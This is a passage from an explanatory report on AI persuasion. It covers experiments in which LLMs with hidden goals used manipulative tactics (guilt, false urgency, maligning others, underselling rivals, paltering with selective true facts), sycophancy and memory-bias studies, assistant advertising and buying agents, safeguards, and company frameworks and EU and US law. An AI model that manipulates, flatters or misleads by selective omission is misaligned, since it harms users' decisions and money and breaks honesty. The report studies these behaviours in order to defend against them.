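The researchers separately measured how often the model tried to manipulate people and whether people changed their minds or acted. To measure the attempts, they used an automated judge to check the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises, false urgency and maligning other groups. The judge found at least one tactic in 30.3 per cent of replies from the model told to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent of replies from the model given only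 a hidden goal.

Even the lower rate could affect many users. If the moves were spread randomly across replies, the chance of meeting at least one in a conversation of five replies would be

1 − (1 − 0.088)⁵ = 0.37,

or 37 per cent. In practice they may cluster in certain conversations, which would make the figure lower.

To measure success, Akbulut and colleagues recorded whether people strengthened or reversed their view, and whether they then acted on it, for example by signing a petition, asking to see a financial adviser or giving up part of a bonus. The researchers had invented the funds, supplements and charities, but participants didn't know this when they decided.

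The manipulative version was usually not more successful than the version with only a hidden goal. On public policy, both beat the cards on three of the four measures, with no detectable difference between the two versions. On finance, the manipulative version strengthened more people's existing views, but the two were about equally good at reversing views and getting people to invest their bonus. On health, the manipulative version reversed more people's views, and the version with only a hidden goal was worse than the cards at strengthening views.

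People were less likely to side with the model in conversations where it tried to manipulate them with guilt or fear, and more likely to when it maligned others or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. The model may have used guilt when someone was already resisting, so this doesn't show that guilt backfires. The researchers tested many such correlations without adjusting for the number of tests, so some could be due to chance.

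A company that only counted manipulative moves would therefore misjudge its model's influence. It would rate the version with only a hidden goal as much safer on policy, although that version changed about as many minds. It would also miss tactics that aren't among the eight listed moves, such as giving a rival book a dull description. Such underselling seems to have been among the most effective tactics in the bookshop.

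Measuring only success would be misleading too. Someone may change their mind because of a good argument, so Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" and avoid the word "manipulative". Failed manipulation also matters, because a guilt trip that doesn't work is still an attempt to get round someone's judgement, and it may work on the next person.

Neither measure transfers reliably from one setting to another. The conversations influenced participants most on finance and least on health, perhaps because Gemini was more cautious about health or because the health cards were unusually persuasive. Indian participants differed from British and American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, they were more likely to take action even though fewer of them strengthened their views. A model that passed a test on British voters could still strongly influence Indian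 investors.

None of these experiments used an assistant that participants had known for months, so they can't show whether a bond with it would add to its influence. In Sabour's experiment, people who trusted AI more made more harmful purchases, but the association was weak enough to be due to chance, and the experiment measured trust in AI generally. Months of use might even protect people by teaching them what their assistant's honest advice sounds like.

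### Advertising in assistants

By December 2026, advertising in assistants was a sizeable business, but companies said they were selling something different from the persuasion in the bookshop. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February, for adults on its free plan and on Go, a low-cost one. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out its main rules:

- Advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers.
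- They carry a label and appear separately from the answer.
- Advertisers can't see chats, memories or personal details, and receive only totals such as the number of clicks.
- No advertisements appear near sensitive topics such as health, mental health and politics, or in accounts that OpenAI believes belong to people under 18.

*OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes further checks, intended to keep advertisements out of conversations with people who seem emotionally vulnerable.

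ChatGPT's advertising business grew quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that by the end of August it was earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. It had about 20,000 advertisers then, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. By 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and advertising was available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

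If OpenAI keeps to its rules, its advertisements are closer to the bookshop's placement-only chatbot than to the persuasive ones. Placement in chat did not work detectably better than search, so the most important rule for preventing manipulation is that advertising must not influence answers. Users can't check whether OpenAI follows this rule, because a single answer that undersells an advertiser's rivals would look like an ordinary opinion.

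The privacy rule keeps conversations from advertisers, but OpenAI can still use them to choose advertisements. OpenAI says it matches advertisements to the current topic, past chats and the user's earlier reactions to advertisements, although users can turn personalisation off. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes an LLM that works out what someone wants from several messages and runs the auctions between advertisers. If the man with the savings had complained about his bank, a rival bank's advertisement could reach him when he might be willing to switch, without the rival knowing anything about him.

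*Advertising in AI Chatbots* (Snyder) reports that when OpenAI announced its advertising plans, its biggest competitors presented themselves as free of advertising and bought Super Bowl commercials to attack the idea. In December, Google, which had already tested advertisements in the AI version of its search engine, was looking for an engineering director to develop them for its Gemini assistant. *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026) reports that the job involves matching advertisements to several messages in a chat. The listing shows what Google intends, but not what it will release or under which rules.

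### Agents that can buy

Some assistants can now make the purchase as well. In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can book travel, negotiate and pay with the user's card. Six weeks later, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, reports that a quarter of them used it daily, mostly for shopping, and that the average purchase was over $200.

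Muse has no advertisements, and Meta says it keeps conversations with Muse out of its advertising systems. Constantin (2026), in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, points out that this separation was only a policy at launch. Meta planned a later version that would make the company technically unable to see what happens in a user's workspace.

Keeping advertisements out doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because Meta also plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them make a sale. If the fee were the same for every seller, Meta would have no reason to favour one paying seller over another. But it would still earn more if Muse preferred them to sellers who don't pay, or suggested buying something the user didn't need. A percentage fee would also make more expensive products more profitable. At 5 per cent, Meta would earn $10 from a $200 coat and $6 from a $120 one. There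 is no evidence yet that such fees affect what Muse recommends, but they would give Meta the same kind of interest that the assistant's maker had in the fund.

OpenAI's rival agents, called Dots, can also make purchases if the user gives them access. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports that on 2 December OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. Under the rules OpenAI published in February, that plan had no advertisements. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says Dots learn what matters to users and look for ways to help before anyone asks. Such an agent can bring up a purchase itself, whereas the chatbots in the bookshop had to wait for a customer.

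These agents generally ask before they commit the user to anything important. Muse stops for approval before consequential actions, and in OpenAI's example a Dot requests a refund on a television only after the user agrees. *Google's Gemini can now use food and ride apps* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Gemini can operate food and taxi apps, but users confirm the final order themselves. Confirmation protects people from purchases they don't want, but much less from a biased choice between products they do want, because someone who approves a coat may never see the ones the agent passed over.

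## Which safeguards work

Disclosure could help people judge a biased recommendation by telling them what is advising them and why. Other safeguards change the AI's arguments, manner or memory, or prepare its users.

### Labels and disclosed instructions

The simplest disclosure is a label stating that an AI wrote the message. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about policy. They told some participants that the author was an AI model, told others that it was a human expert, and gave the rest no author. The arguments moved support by 9.7 points on average. Compared with no label, the AI label changed this by 0.1 points (plausible range −1.7 to 2.0), although almost 95 per cent of the people who saw it believed it. Earlier results, reviewed by Noels and colleagues,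 were more mixed, but some of those studies measured how persuasive people found a message rather than whether it changed their minds.

A label also fails to reduce persuasion in conversation. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy with facts and was instructed to hide its goal. The chatbot moved people by 12.6 points without disclosure and by 13.1 with a prominent label identifying it as AI. At least 98 per cent of people in every group already knew they were talking to an AI, so the label gave them little new information.

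A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal. The shift in this group was only 6.3 points. These people argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative. They didn't cut the conversation short, but everyone had to complete at least two exchanges. Outside an experiment, some people might leave at once.

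Telling people a chatbot's purpose therefore seems to work much better than telling them it is an AI. But this depends on whoever deployed the chatbot being honest about its purpose, and the effect may wear off once people have seen the same notice many times. It may also work less well in shopping, since Salvi and colleagues' chatbots kept most of their influence over which book people chose despite "Sponsored" labels and a warning.

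Disclosure can also continue during the conversation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 488 people sought advice from an LLM with a harmful hidden aim. For some of them, the interface tagged manipulative replies, highlighted the wording and named the tactic and the incentive it might serve. Their beliefs moved 78 per cent less towards the hidden aim than those of people who did not see the tags.

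That is the largest reduction in any of these experiments, but the researchers had built the manipulative LLM themselves. A tool for ordinary assistants would have to recognise manipulation without knowing the aim behind it. It could probably flag a guilt trip, but would find much less to highlight in a dull description of a rival product.

### An instruction to be accurate

A developer can restrict what the AI may claim instead of warning the listener. The best test of this is *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. An LLM then argued either for or against it. Fact-checking in the first three experiments classed about nine in ten of the theories as false.

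The table shows how far belief moved, in points.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Without the accuracy instruction, GPT-4o was on average not detectably more persuasive when arguing against conspiracy theories than when arguing for them. OpenAI's own safeguards made little difference, since the standard model argued for conspiracy theories almost as readily as a version without them. In both experiments, participants thought the misleading AI was about as unbiased as the one that argued against the theory.

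Truth did have an advantage in other respects. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against a theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued for one. People were also more cautious about what they would post publicly. In the fourth experiment, arguments against a theory cut the share of people willing to post in its favour by 24 percentage points, while arguments for a theory raised it by at most 9 points, an increase that could be due to chance. These were mock posts that were never published.

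Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments reduced the share of false claims in its arguments for conspiracies from 23 to 6 per cent and cut those arguments' effect by about 60 per cent. Its arguments against conspiracies stayed about as effective.

Part of the reduction came from conversations in which GPT-4o stopped promoting the theory. This happened in 14.8 per cent of cases, often because the model talked itself out of the theory as it set out the facts, and belief then fell by 14.4 points. If *x* is the average rise in the remaining 85.2 per cent,

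0.852 × *x* − 0.148 × 14.4 = 4.55,

which makes *x* about 7.8 points. So even where GPT-4o still argued for the theory, it had only about two-thirds of its earlier effect. This is a rough comparison, because the model may have given up on the theories that were hardest to defend.

One newer model, GPT-5.2, usually did not promote conspiracy theories, even without an instruction to be accurate. In the fourth experiment, the researchers allowed every model to invent evidence. When they told GPT-5.2 to argue for a conspiracy theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5 per cent of conversations and refused in another 15.6 per cent. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points. A company can therefore build this safeguard into a capable model, but someone who wants to spread a conspiracy theory can use a different model.

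Corrections also worked. After the first experiment, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. But the participants got the correction immediately, from researchers who knew which claims were false. The man with the savings would get one only if someone discovered that his assistant had misled him.

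### Why a truth rule doesn't stop selective truth

Even under the accuracy instruction, GPT-4o increased belief in conspiracies by 4.6 points. In Costello and colleagues' first three experiments, belief also rose in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points respectively. The AI could mislead with true statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, which is known as paltering.

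Suppose there are ten equally important facts about the fund, five in its favour and five against. Each favourable fact doubles the odds that the fund is a good choice, and each unfavourable one halves them. (These numbers are invented, and the facts are independent.) Someone who starts at even odds and hears all ten ends up where they began:

2⁵ × (½)⁵ = 1.

If the assistant mentions only the five favourable facts, the odds become 2⁵, or 32 to 1, which is a probability of 97 per cent. All five statements would pass a fact-check, but the listener is wrong to assume that the assistant chose them fairly.

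Preventing misleading omissions would require a rule about what the assistant must include, such as the strongest points against its recommendation. Costello and colleagues didn't test such a rule, and it would be harder to enforce because a checker would need to know what the assistant could have mentioned. The lack of such a rule matters most for users who trust AI. Their beliefs moved further in both directions, so they benefited more from accurate arguments but were also harmed more by misleading ones.

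### Less warmth, flattery and memory

Design limits target the bond between user and assistant. The trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that making a model more distant reduces attachment without making it less helpful. But the distant versions were less engaging and improved people's mood by about 2.5 points less after each conversation.

After saying goodbye to the coldest version, 16 per cent of people felt worse, compared with no more than 4 per cent for any other version. A moderately reserved assistant therefore looks like the better choice. It would probably reduce attachment with few drawbacks, but nobody has shown that it would also reduce persuasion, and in the flood-barrier experiment the plain assistant persuaded people most.

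Users seem to mind when an assistant stops flattering them. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave the same OpenAI model different instructions and repeatedly challenged its answers to factual questions. Its accuracy was 82 per cent when they told it to put accuracy before agreement, 60 per cent with no special instructions and 9 per cent when they told it to flatter strongly. Then 398 people either discussed policy with one of the versions or got its feedback on emails they had written. They rated the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and less trustworthy than the one with no special instructions. The emails were about equally good whichever version people used.

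Making a chatbot more flattering than usual brings a company no clear reward. Naveed and Fain's flattering versions were rated no higher than the ordinary one. In an experiment for Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), people found an extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than a standard one. But when 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI for *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 55 per cent most wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one. Companies therefore seem to have little reason to add more flattery, but they may lose some approval if they remove it.

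Ordinary flattery may also do less damage than people fear. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, 1,500 participants made decisions about matters such as investing and giving money away. The standard chatbot offered 63 per cent more arguments for what they were already inclined to do than against it. Yet it brought people with opposite inclinations 0.22 standard deviations closer together, probably because it also gave them useful information. A version designed to be more sycophantic removed most of that benefit, so limiting flattery would still be worthwhile.

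Limits on memory are harder to judge. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models stored notes about a user's beliefs, then asked questions that called for a neutral answer. For the median model, the notes biased the answer in 97 per cent of cases. The researchers had searched for cases that would produce this error, so the figure doesn't show how often it happens in ordinary use. They also found only a weak relationship between avoiding such errors and making good use of relevant notes, which suggests that a company could reduce the problem without giving up memory.

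In Kirk's trial, switching memory off made little difference to attachment or to how helpful people found the model. People who rely on an assistant for ongoing work would probably lose more without memory. Letting users correct what the assistant remembers may be a better remedy. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that memory systems readily updated when users themselves retracted a mistaken belief. When only the assistant objected to the belief, one system became much less sycophantic later, but another hardly changed. However, users can only retract what they know the assistant has kept, and ChatGPT's redesigned memory makes that harder to trace.

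### Warnings and lessons

A warning doesn't require the persuader's cooperation. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with an LLM trying to change their views. Some first read a few sentences explaining that people can prompt LLMs to persuade or manipulate, and that an LLM may present information selectively. This cut the change in their views by 48 per cent, with a plausible range of 37 to 60 per cent. The reduction was only about 2 points on a 100-point scale, because the conversations had changed people's views less than in many other experiments.

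Telling people which side the LLM would argue for, in addition to the warning, brought no detectable improvement. The idea that an AI may have a motive may therefore protect people more than the details do. The warning didn't detectably reduce people's general trust in AI, but the experiments didn't test whether it would make them resist good advice.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a longer lesson in which people played the part of an LLM in training. Their odds of doing what an AI persuader wanted were 42 per cent lower than those of people who had watched a video about the history of AI. This estimate is uncertain because the study had only 274 participants, and the plausible range runs from 4 to 65 per cent. The AI's success rate fell both for an appeal from a real charity and for a demand for money with no stated cause, so the lesson may make people more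 resistant to persuasion in general, not just better at spotting bad requests.

Knowledge of AI may not be what protects people, since those in the flood-barrier experiment who rated their own knowledge highly followed the assistant more. Both studies also measured the effect straight away. Someone who has used the same helpful assistant for a year may no longer be thinking about a warning from the first day.

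### What the companies test for

AI companies publish frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) limits tracking to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

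Several experts objected to the change. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Goldman and Kahn (*OpenAI updated its safety framework*, 2025) that it was a mistake given how persuasive LLMs were becoming. Courtney Radsch of the Brookings Institution said it ignored the danger to children, people who know little about AI, and people living under authoritarian governments. An anonymous AI safety researcher defended the decision, arguing that persuasion is hard to test before release and that its harms are less clear-cut than those of a biological weapon.

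In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz could find only one technical ground for OpenAI's removal of persuasion from the framework, the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He accepts that a company can leave out harms that society can deal with after they start, but argues that by then persuasion might be impossible to stop or undo. The evidence partly supports OpenAI, since the effects of single conversations mostly fade and corrections can reverse them. But the effects fade only if the persuasion stops, and somebody has to notice it before they can correct it. The argument that persuasion is hard to test is also weaker now that several teams have measured it in experiments with thousands of people.

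Google, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. A Google representative told Axios that the company's tests include human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets an alarm level for models that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts and so add to the risk of severe harm. Google calls this level exploratory. It recommends only moderate security for such models because it expects the harm to develop slowly and society to be able to defend itself.

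Google's threshold covers misuse by others that could cause large-scale harm. It wouldn't cover an assistant that nudges each customer towards a slightly worse product to benefit the assistant's maker. The framework also leaves the decision to Google. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in the newsletter frontierrisk, criticises this reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

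Anthropic acknowledged the risks of highly persuasive models in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It made no commitments about them, saying that researchers did not yet understand AI persuasion well enough.

### What the law forbids

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision. It also bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the AI materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Loneliness isn't a listed vulnerability, so the second ban might not cover the woman whom the campaign approached on a lonely evening.

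Article 50 has applied since August 2026 and requires providers to ensure that people know when they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that this kind of disclosure made no difference in their experiment.

A separate EU regulation on political advertising, in full effect since October 2025, requires advertisements to name their sponsor. A campaign that uses personal data to target people needs their explicit consent and must explain how it selected them. It may not profile them using sensitive data such as political opinions or ethnicity. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that the regulation doesn't govern AI chatbots, but they consider it a better model for regulating them than Article 50. The regulation's limits on targeting protect privacy but probably do little to reduce persuasion, because tailoring adds little to a good political argument.

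Some US states have passed laws on companion chatbots. New York's took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require operators to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York also requires regular reminders that the companion isn't human, while California requires a notice when users could mistake it for a person. California adds protections for children, including reminders to take a break, and lets injured users sue. Neither law regulates what a companion recommends.

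Suppose the man with the savings lives in Ireland and asks his assistant to help him choose a washing machine. The assistant is as kind as ever and recommends a sponsor's model without mentioning that the sponsor paid for this. Everything it tells him is true, but a rival machine at the same price would last longer.

He knows the assistant is an AI, so Article 50 has no further effect. Under Article 5, a regulator could argue that hiding the payment and selectively praising one machine was a deceptive technique. The regulator would still have to show significant harm, and a washing machine that wears out a year early probably isn't enough. Article 5 also covers harm to groups, so small losses to a million customers might count together, but that reading is uncertain. The ban on exploiting vulnerability doesn't apply, because being fond of an assistant is neither a disability nor an economic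 situation.

Older consumer law fits the case better. The EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive treats a trader's hiding of the commercial intent behind a recommendation as misleading if it is likely to change an average customer's decision. The directive doesn't require significant harm. The authorities would still have to find out about the payment, which neither the customer nor a fact-checker could see in the conversation.

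The company could also comply by adding a short notice that it earns a commission. The assistant could probably keep recommending the inferior machine just as warmly, and the bookshop experiment suggests that many customers would still buy it.
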